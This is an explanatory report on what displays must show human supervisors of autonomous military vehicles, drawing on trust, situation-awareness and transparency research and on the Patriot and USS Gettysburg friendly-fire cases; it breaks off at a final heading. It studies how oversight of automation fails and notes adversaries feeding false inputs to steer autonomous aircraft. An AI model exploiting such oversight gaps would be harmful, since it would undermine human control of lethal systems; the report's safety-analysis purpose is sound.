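# Situation awareness and trust as requirements for displays used to supervise autonomous military systems

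## What must a display preserve when a human supervises autonomous systems?

In supervisory control, a person sets an automated system's goals, monitors it and intervenes when needed, while software handles the moment-to-moment control. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and much of the research on it concerns aircraft cockpits, process plants and ships. Armed forces want it for uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels, partly because one person could then supervise several at once.

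The supervisor rarely sees the vehicles and learns about them through a display, typically a map with status panels, video and alerts. With a poor display, a supervisor can have full authority over a vehicle but not know when to use it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, say a display should maintain the supervisor's situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. It should also keep the supervisor's trust in line with what the system can do. Once software takes over the work, situation awareness tends to decline and trust tends to stop matching the system's abilities.

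### Operating, approving and supervising

In a hypothetical mission, an operator at a ground station supervises four uncrewed aircraft searching a stretch of coast for a mobile missile launcher. Each aircraft has a planned route. Twenty minutes in, Aircraft 3 turns off its route and heads inland without an order from the operator.

An operator flying the aircraft by hand would have made the turn and would know why. Under management by consent, the onboard software proposes the detour and waits for the operator's approval. Under management by exception, a looser scheme, the software carries out the detour after a set delay unless the operator vetoes it. When the operator only supervises, the aircraft turns without waiting for approval or a veto. The operator finds out from the display, if at all, and then has to decide whether to intervene.

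Sources draw the boundaries of supervisory control differently. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, treats management by consent and management by exception as two methods of supervisory control. On its ten-step scale, level 1 is manual operation and level 10 is a computer that ignores the human. Consent falls at roughly levels 3 to 5 and exception at about level 6. The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the office of its chief scientist Mica Endsley, limits supervisory control to systems that sense, decide and act on their own while a human can still set goals and intervene. At the time, ground-based pilots still controlled most of the service's remotely piloted aircraft manually, waypoint to waypoint, or through flight management computers.

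The evidence is mixed on whether it is safer for automation to wait for a human's approval (consent) or to act unless the human intervenes (exception). Chen and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which participants controlled one, two or four uncrewed aircraft with a decision aid whose reliability the experimenters set. Consent gave the best ratio of targets destroyed to missiles fired and the highest situation awareness, with manual control next and exception last. Awareness fell under all three schemes as the number of aircraft rose. In a similar comparison by the same group in 2004, consent had no significant performance advantage, and participants hardly used the automation.

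The engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the outcome. Aircraft 3 tests the operator's ability to monitor and intervene, but an operator who had already told the software when it may leave a route would have less to work out.

The Air Force uses "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control, but the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review, reserves the phrase for systems so fast or so busy that nobody expects a human to step in before an error occurs. The human can then only switch the automation off or change its behaviour from outside. US weapons policy leaves open how closely a human must follow events. A 2012 Defense Department directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use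 of force, which, as the National Academies point out, does not require real-time control. The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that provides traceable feedback on system status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions.

### What the operator has to know

Endsley's standard definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) treats attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness.

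For the operator of the four aircraft, perception means noticing that Aircraft 3 is off its route, that nobody ordered the turn, and that its radar-warning receiver has just detected a signal. Comprehension means working out that the software is steering around what it has classed as an air-defence radar, and that the detour leaves part of the coast unsearched. Projection means foreseeing that the aircraft, on its present heading, will enter a corridor full of friendly helicopters in four minutes, and that if it rejoins its route later it will lack the fuel to finish.

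Professionals often fail at the first of these levels. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Muthard and Wickens in which experimenters introduced changes that should have led to a new flight plan, and pilots detected only about 30% of them. In a 2001 study by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots caught one of 32 unexpected changes in an automation aid's mode. The sample is small, but the result is directly relevant to Aircraft 3, whose software has just changed what it is doing without an order.

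An event on one vehicle can also keep an operator from noticing an event elsewhere. In 2009 Parasuraman and colleagues had participants monitor video from one uncrewed aircraft and one ground vehicle while target icons occasionally shifted position on a map. Participants often missed the shifts, especially when a shift occurred just as the ground vehicle stopped and its status bar flashed. An operator dealing with a warning from Aircraft 1 could likewise miss the turn by Aircraft 3.

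The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, several of them military, where situation awareness predicted performance. This count doesn't give the share of studies that found the link, but it covers a wide range of work.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an action

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation or leaving a system unchecked. They relate the two using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, situation awareness, self-confidence and lack of time can break the link between trust and reliance. For example,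 an operator may distrust one aircraft and still leave it unchecked because another is about to run out of fuel.

Operators' reliance on an automated aid can differ widely from their trust in it. In a 2007 study by Beck and colleagues, 84% of participants tended not to use an automated target-detection aid even though they knew it was better than they were. Chen and colleagues attribute such choices to a wish to keep control of the decision. Reliance also depends on when the aid's answer appears. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants who made their own decision before seeing the aid's answer tended to stick with it, even when the aid's answer was better. Those who saw the answer together with the target scene relied on the aid too much. One explanation is that reconsidering a decision takes effort, while accepting the aid's answer saves it. Whatever the cause, a designer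 who records only how often operators accept advice learns about their reliance but little about their trust.

In Lee and See's account, trust in automation is based on beliefs about three things. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An operator might know that Aircraft 3 has avoided radars successfully all week (performance) without knowing that its receiver confuses ships' navigation radars with air defences (process).

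### Misuse, disuse and appropriate trust

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" and "disuse" for poor reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead people to miss the automation's failures. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For disuse, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost their benefits.

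Trust is appropriate, or calibrated, when it matches what the system can do, but an overall match is not enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether it tracks particular functions and moments. An operator who trusts all four aircraft "fairly well" may be right on average but still misjudge how well Aircraft 3's receiver works near a busy port.

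Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, cross the accuracy of the automation with the operator's response. Applied to Aircraft 3, their scheme gives five outcomes:

| The detour | The operator's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Right: the radar is real | Leaves the aircraft alone | Proper use |
| Right: the radar is real | Orders it back to its route | Disuse; the aircraft flies into danger |
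| Wrong: the signal came from a ship | Leaves the aircraft alone | Misuse; a gap in the search, and a conflict with the helicopters |
| Wrong: the signal came from a ship | Orders it back to its route | Proper disuse |
| Wrong: the signal came from a ship | Orders it onto another bad course | Error |

The 2010 Army review takes a simple rule from Dzindolet and colleagues, that operators should intervene only when their own decision is more likely to be correct than the system's. If the operator would be right 70% of the time in such a case and the software 90%, the operator should leave the aircraft alone. The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious, but losing an aircraft is plainly worse than losing a few kilometres of search. It also requires operators to know their own accuracy, which people commonly overestimate.

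False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose an alarm sounds for 95% of unsafe detours and 5% of safe ones. If ten detours in a thousand are unsafe, the alarm will sound about 59 times, and only nine or ten of those detours will be unsafe. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will sooner or later ignore a correct warning.

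### Workload and transparency

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a rating questionnaire. Automation does not reliably lower workload. The U.S. Air Force paper repeats an old complaint from aviation that automation adds work in busy phases such as landing and removes it in quiet ones. It also notes that automation often replaces visible manual tasks with less visible mental ones. In the 2002 experiment with one, two or four aircraft, participants who had to approve the actions of a 95% reliable aid reported more workload than those who could only veto them, because they kept double-checking the aid.

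Workload also affects how well people monitor automation. In experiments compared by Lee and See, people who only had to watch the automation caught almost all its failures, while those who had other tasks as well and worked with highly reliable automation caught fewer. Experienced pilots showed the same pattern.

Transparency is the extent to which a display reveals a system's state, intentions, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. The 2014 Army report sorts this information by level in its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. The report also states that transparency need not raise trust, because an operator who sees that a system is unreliable should trust it less. Lee and See likewise advise designers: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Endsley's later paper *Supporting Human-AI Teams* distinguishes transparency, which is current and prospective,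 from explanation, which is mainly retrospective. While Aircraft 3 is still turning, the operator needs to know where it is going and why. A full account of how its receiver classifies signals can wait until after the mission.

### Why awareness does not guarantee appropriate trust

Trust should be treated separately from situation awareness, because an operator can understand the battle but misjudge the automation, or the reverse. Endsley's paper separates awareness of the task, of the automated agent and of the teamwork between them. An operator fully aware of the agent would presumably know how far to trust it, but an operator can lack that awareness and still understand the task well. For example, one operator is aware of the whole battle, including the coast, the helicopters and the likely launcher sites, but remembers two false radar warnings from last week and orders Aircraft 3 back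 into the range of a real radar. Another knows that the receiver is unreliable near ports and rightly doubts the detour, but has not noticed the helicopters and sends the aircraft across their path. Better-calibrated trust would not have prevented this second error, which is shown in the last row of the table.

Trust depends on more than what an operator knows about a system. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when complete understanding is impractical, and an operator watching four aircraft cannot check the signal processing of each. Trust can also lag behind what an operator has just learned. In process-control experiments by Lee and Moray, it fell over time after a fault and took time to recover. Features unrelated to a system's competence can also affect trust. In a target-detection study, more realistic imagery led people to trust and rely on the system's cues more.

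Situation awareness and trust affect each other. An operator who trusts the aircraft highly tends to check them less often, so awareness falls, and trust stays high because small faults go unnoticed. Distrust can also persist, because an operator who takes Aircraft 3 back under manual control doesn't see how its software would have handled the next radar, and so has little evidence on which to trust it again.

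## Why do displays built for operating a system fail its supervisor?

A pilot flying by hand can manage with a few instruments because they already know why the aircraft is turning and what should happen next. When software makes the turn, a supervisor looking at the same instruments sees the heading change, but not the reason for it, what the software will do next, or the state of the sensor that prompted it.

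Control rooms had this weakness long before uncrewed vehicles did. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve opened to reduce pressure and then stuck open. Nothing in the control room showed that the valve was stuck, and no instrument showed the coolant level in the reactor core. The operators judged the level from a reading elsewhere in the system while hundreds of alarms went off, and they kept believing wrong explanations as the core overheated.

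### How supervisors fall out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people respond slowly or poorly when they must take over a task from automation. It begins while the automation is still working. Operators who plan a route themselves remember the threats, fuel and timing because they had to weigh them, whereas those who watch software plan it can approve of the result without weighing any of these.

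Faults then become harder to notice, because operators check a reliable system less often and watching for something that almost never happens is tiring. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) quotes an American general who described an air-defence crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years and considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from these crews.

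Automation also changes the feedback that operators receive, sometimes without alerting them. In slides from 2000, Endsley lists the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, in which the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a similar problem aboard the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to one reconstruction, the ship's Aegis combat system automatically gave the airliner a new track number. By the time the crew asked for an update under the old number, Aegis had matched that number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier, which would explain why several of them reported that the airliner was descending. Aegis had no alert for such a change. Another explanation is that the crew misread falling range figures as altitude, which would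 also suggest a problem with the display.

Even after noticing a fault, the supervisor is not ready to act. The operator in the missile-launcher search has four minutes before Aircraft 3 enters the helicopter corridor, and must spend some of that time finding out that the software has reacted to a radar, which mode it is in and what it will do next. An operator who rarely flies by hand may also have lost some of the skill needed to correct the aircraft's course.

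In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this account with a navigation task. Participants worked with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to make decisions, and kept varying amounts of control themselves. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control participants had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. If they are right, adding data to the screen will not by itself restore awareness, because a passive reader can have all the data and still not work out what they mean.

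### Better routine work, worse recovery

One experiment cannot show how general the effect is. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. In their scheme, a task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when software takes on later stages or does more within a stage, for example by choosing an action outright instead of offering a list. Software that only classifies a radar signal for Aircraft 3 is less automated than software that also picks the detour and flies it.

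Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and correlated the rankings. The correlation runs from +1, when a measure always rises with automation, to −1, when it always falls.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
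| Rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine work is well supported. The harm after a breakdown is less certain but statistically significant. Of the nine experiments that measured it, five found harm and only one found a clear benefit. Endsley and Kiris's results fit the pattern closely, with values of −0.84 for both recovery and situation awareness and no change in workload. Across all the experiments, the fall in situation awareness was barely statistically significant. Five of the eleven found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain.

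Onnasch and colleagues also looked at the step from software that analyses information to software that chooses an action. In the six experiments that included this step, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. They concluded that people recover much better if they still choose the actions themselves. The recovery figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and the same research group ran both.

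*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives the idea some independent support. In a simulated weapons task, a computer found and identified the target, then either the pilot or the computer made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots who made that decision responded faster to a monitoring task than those under full automation.

Onnasch and colleagues found no safe intermediate level of automation, because each increase seemed to bring some added risk. Researchers had hoped that an intermediate level would give most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes such levels as a way to keep operators involved.

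In a later reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because the behaviour of such systems emerges from many interactions. They would rather derive design principles inductively. Their objection has some force, since 14 of the 18 experiments used students and only three used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to settle the question. Recent research on driving is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies found partial automation left drivers with a poor level of workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

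For designers, the largest gap in the evidence is about displays. Onnasch and colleagues checked whether clearer displays of the automation's state weakened the trade-off and found no effect, but they had too few experiments to conclude that good displays do not help. The trade-off is therefore a reasonable warning about automation, but it gives little indication of how much of the loss a display could prevent.

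### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything the radar detected would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft.

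During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the pilot's aircraft.

The first friendly aircraft Patriot shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The board of inquiry found that Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, as it began its descent (UK Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, 2004). The software's criteria covered the many such missiles available worldwide, but the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

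A symbol on the crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They interrogated the track with IFF (Identification Friend or Foe), which sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for the right reply, but no reply came. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The failed IFF check added less evidence than it seemed to. Patriot's software counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were checking its conclusion against evidence it had already used. The lack of a reply also had innocent explanations that nobody in the control station could see. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the aircrew did not know because certain power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all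 coalition aircraft used.

The crew also lacked a picture of the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. The board judged that a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It described no on-screen indication of how broad the criteria were or how closely the track fitted them. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A trend display can make that kind of change easier to notice.

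The second shootdown followed an attempt to prevent a repeat of the first. Hawley recounts that commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but had their launchers put on standby, so that someone could check before anything fired. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks".

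The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18.

Hawley says that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the heat of the moment. In Endsley's three-level model, this was a failure of projection. A launcher's operator needs to see whether it is ready or on standby. The director also needed to see what the system would do once that status changed.

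### How much of the blame belongs to the display

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were a poor match for the war. The system had been set up for heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days it faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition sorties. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units deployed could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in a million would then be enough to produce a shootdown.

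Patriot's success against missiles made its weakness easy to overlook. It engaged all nine missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But by Hawley's count, two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft. An operator who based their trust on its record against missiles would have trusted the system too much when it classified an ambiguous track. Lee and See describe this as a problem of specificity, in which trust that suits one function of a system may not suit another.

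Training encouraged the mistake. The Ministry of Defence found that instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had completed training that concentrated on generic threats and not on recognising false alarms. Cummings and colleagues quote the Army's assessment that soldiers were "100% reliant" on Patriot. Hawley says that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced both the training and the experience of its crews, then drilled them in fixed procedures. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one, whatever the rules require.

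Ding puts more weight on how the Army and its contractor Raytheon developed Patriot. They tested it with operators late, when basic changes were too expensive. Operational tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. Exercises had also revealed poor IFF performance. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have done much better, because they would still have had very little time and information for deciding whether to overrule the system.

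The evidence does not support blaming the display alone. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training, routing and the faulty IFF, but not the screen. A crew with a better screen might still have fired if they had only a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the symbol. But better training could not have given the Patriot crew the air picture they lacked. The Defense Science Board therefore wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training together.

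By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that Patriot was not always right and taught crews how to query the system's classifications. But similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

### The *Gettysburg* shootdown

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. As in the Patriot cases, operators trusted an identification system that was not working.

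The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists faults that included out-of-date IFF video and IFF data that did not match other tracking data. The ship had also lost Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, for about three hours that evening. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was down. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had come on shift while the jets were returning to their carrier.

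Operators saw the two jets tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. They took the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the fleet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed distractions and the "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. They also found that the commanding officer had low situation awareness and that the ship's combat centre team could not help the officer regain it. For almost five minutes after the first report that the ship was firing on friendly aircraft, a battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire.

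This case is good evidence that supervisors need to see the health of the systems that feed their display. A missing friendly reply means almost nothing when IFF isn't working, but the tag "unknown" looks the same whether it is working or not. The case is weaker evidence about how well the crew understood automated reasoning, since their false belief was about whether equipment was working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasised poor integrated training, weak backup among the cruiser's crew and a lack of cohesion in the strike group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with that group. Even so, the Navy said it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that *Gettysburg* shares with many other warships.

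### What combat adds

In most of the laboratory experiments, the automation failed on its own, but in war an enemy can cause the failure and try to hide it. In *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025) discuss uncrewed aircraft that would fly alongside crewed fighters and jam enemy radars. They expect Chinese forces to feed such aircraft false data, following a doctrine of "hide the real and inject the false". An enemy that has worked out an aircraft's standard response to a signal can exploit it. For example, if Aircraft 3 always turns away from a certain radar, the enemy could use a cheap transmitter to steer it away from the missile launcher.

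An operator would struggle to spot such a trick because the decoy and the real radar could produce the same warning on the display. Software could test its inputs for deception, but Hayhurst and colleagues point out that an enemy could also learn to defeat standard tests. They suggest placing electronic-warfare experts close to the front to update the aircraft without depending on vulnerable data links.

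When a link fails, a map can keep showing an aircraft where it was a minute ago. The supervisor may then mistake an old position for a current one, or assume that a missing report means nothing is there. Working sensors can also contradict each other. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. IFF and Link 16 were also unreliable, so the crew had little left to check a doubtful track against.

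Crews may not have time to check what the software has done. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Cummings and colleagues say a crew has about 15 seconds to veto an automatic Patriot launch, which they consider too short to deal with false targets or to confirm an aircraft's identity by other means. The two figures may measure different parts of the decision. Both leave little time for checking, and some of that time pressure would remain with any display.

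The supervisor usually has other tasks as well. Cummings and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The operators gave only high-level instructions and did no manual flying. With 16 missiles, their performance and situation awareness fell significantly, whether events came slowly or quickly. Hayhurst and colleagues see a similar risk with robotic wingmen, because a 14-inch tablet has limited room for real-time data and too much data can overload the person reading it.

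More human control is not always the remedy. Hawley accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who insisted on checking each engagement, and that distrust would then be the more dangerous error. The Patriot crews of 2003 needed to slow down and question a single track, while a crew facing such a salvo would need to let the software proceed without checking each engagement. A display that shows both crews only a symbol labelled as a missile does not help them tell which situation they are in.

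## What should a supervisor's display be required to show?

The software behind a display usually holds far more data than anyone could read, so a designer who wants to improve on a bare symbol has to choose what to show. Human-factors engineers first list the decisions the supervisor's tasks require, then work out what the supervisor needs to know for each one, and only then decide what goes on the screen. This is harder than usual with autonomous vehicles, because designers often have to write the requirements before anyone has done the supervisor's job.

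### Interviews about a future job

For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles, who had done the existing jobs closest to supervising autonomous systems. The US Office of Naval Research funded the interviews, which took place over four months in 2012. Twenty-two of the experts had worked as vehicle operators, 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders, many in more than one role. Their vehicles ranged from uncrewed boats to the Reaper, a large armed aircraft.

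The experts took part in four groups, and later groups worked on what earlier ones had helped produce. Cook and Smallman began with a draft matrix, with the roles as rows and four activities as columns: monitor, detect, assess and decide. For Aircraft 3, the operator would monitor its route, detect the turn, assess whether the radar warning is sound, and decide whether to send the aircraft back. A specialist in uncrewed boats reviewed the draft, followed by five experts from a military test site.

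Thirteen experts from a commercial drone company then took coloured highlighters and marked how people and automation shared each task in 2012. They also marked how the two should share it about 20 years later, when one person would manage several vehicles on several missions. The scale had five categories, which Cook and Smallman explained with the task of detecting faults in a vehicle:

| Category | How the fault comes to light |
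|---|---|
| Fully human | The operator watches the readings and finds every fault |
| Human delegated | Software flags every abnormal reading, and the operator decides which ones matter |
| Human supervised | Software flags a selection, and the operator approves or dismisses each alert |
| Nearly autonomous | Software decides which readings matter, and the operator has a limited time to dismiss an alert |
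| Fully autonomous | Software decides, and the operator cannot review the result |

"Human supervised" is close to management by consent, and "nearly autonomous" is close to management by exception. The experts classed the vast majority of tasks as fully human in 2012, including everything the mission commander did. For the future, they assigned much of the detecting and assessing to software but kept people more involved in choosing a course of action, in the commander's tasks and in critical events.

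That division fits Onnasch and colleagues' finding that people recover better from a breakdown if they still choose the actions themselves. But it is weak support, because the interviewers had told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical and that automation should assist people without replacing them. This gave the experts some encouragement to keep the decisions for humans.

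The last group, eight trainers from a US Air Force training centre, considered what someone supervising fault-detection software would need to know. They consistently wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once, but were willing to look up other details, such as exactly how long the problem had lasted and would last. Cook and Smallman avoided asking any of the experts which display formats they liked, because their earlier research had shown that people have poor intuitions about displays.

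### What the existing displays lacked

The experts spent much of their effort making up for the shortcomings of their equipment. "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds," a pilot trainer told the interviewers. Some operators marked a reading's starting value on their screens with dry-erase markers because the display did little to show change over time. Cook and Smallman also found confusing modes, little insight into the automation, and colours whose meaning varied from one system to another.

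On the Reaper, for example, one alert warns the pilot that the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft is in a mode that temporarily puts speed ahead of altitude, and it will correct itself. It will not do so if the cause is a speed lever in the ground station that is not fully forward. The alert is the same in both cases, so the pilot has to search other screens for the cause, even though the system already has the information needed to identify it.

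A supervisor's display should be required to show the probable cause of each alert and indicate whether the problem will clear without help. Cook and Smallman concluded more broadly that displays should let supervisors see a reading drift away from normal before it sets off an alarm. A supervisor of several vehicles who only responds to alarms could face more of them than one person can handle.

The interviews are good evidence of what hampered operators in 2012 but weaker evidence of what a supervisor of many vehicles needs, because none of the experts had done that job and, as Cook and Smallman acknowledge, the experts had little experience of trusting automation. The interviews also did not test whether people perform better with the information the trainers asked for.

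### The SAT model

The trainers' list applies to fault detection, while the SAT model, introduced in the 2014 Army report, gives designers categories they can use for any autonomous system. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) defines the model's levels as follows.

- Level 1 is the system's current state, goals, intentions and plans.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints and opportunities it takes into account when it plans.
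- Level 3 is its projection of future states, with the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

The SAT levels are modelled on Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what a display shows, whether or not the operator understands it. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas a designer can supply any SAT level without the others. For example, a screen could warn that Aircraft 3 will enter the helicopter corridor without explaining why it turned.

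The model places uncertainty in Level 3 because predictions depend on things nobody knows precisely. In practice, designers also show uncertainty about what a system has already detected. On an experimental display for a robot that carries supplies for infantry, halos around the icons showed how uncertain the robot's detections were.

For Aircraft 3, just after its turn, the display might carry the following text. The figures are invented.

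| Content | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | Off planned route. Flying inland to avoid a threat. Will rejoin at Waypoint 7. Coast search paused. |
| Level 2 | Signal classed as air-defence radar. Minimum distance from such radars: 20 km. Seaward detour rejected: too much fuel. |
| Level 3 | Enters helicopter corridor in 4 min. 12 km of coast left unsearched. Too little fuel to finish the search after rejoining. |
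| Uncertainty | Air-defence radar 60%, ship's radar 40%. One sensor, one detection. Helicopter positions 3 min old. |

An operator who sees only the Level 1 text learns that the turn is deliberate but cannot judge it. Level 2 gives the reason for the detour, which lets the operator contribute knowledge that the software lacks. If friendly forces destroyed the only air-defence radar in the area yesterday, for example, the operator can tell the software to disregard the signal. Level 3 shows the conflict with the helicopters while there is still time to order a different detour. The uncertainty line gives the operator a reason to use some of that time to check the signal, perhaps by turning Aircraft 2's camera towards its source to look for a ship.

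The other three aircraft need text as well, and four lines for each of the four aircraft would put 16 messages on the screen. A designer who followed the Air Force trainers' preferences might keep a short Level 1 line in view for every aircraft, such as "On route, searching, next turn in 6 min". Level 3 text could appear automatically when it contains a conflict, and the operator could open the rest.

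A display can show a projection only if software has calculated it. If the route planner has no data on the helicopter corridor, the most important line in the table will be missing, and the operator may assume from its absence that the route is clear. Requirements for the display are therefore also requirements for the software and its data feeds.

### What the three levels can miss

Lee and See described trust as based on a system's performance, process and purpose. In 2012 Lee proposed that displays should show all three, along with the system's past performance, in a simple graphical form that would not overwhelm the operator. The SAT model drew on this work and so is compatible with it, but its levels are organised around the current decision, while Lee's categories also cover facts that stay true from one decision to the next.

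An operator could read every line about Aircraft 3 without learning that three of its last eight radar warnings near ports came from ships (performance) or that engineers designed the receiver for use over deserts (purpose). Either fact would help the operator judge where to trust the receiver and where to doubt it. A designer who fills in the SAT levels from live mission data alone could easily leave both out.

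Lyons and Havig (2014) also influenced the SAT model. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, cite them for the view that transparency should be mutual, with people and software understanding each other's reasoning and uncertainties. On this view, the display for Aircraft 3 should also show how the software has interpreted the operator's priorities, for example "Your priorities: 1. avoid threats, 2. finish the search". An operator who had meant the reverse order could then correct the software before the next detour.

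*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* extends the SAT model in this direction. For instance, the supply robot's display included the robot's estimate of what the soldiers around it were doing. The extension matters most when software acts on a guess about what people are doing or want, because a wrong guess can produce a sensible plan for the wrong goal.

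### What official policy demands

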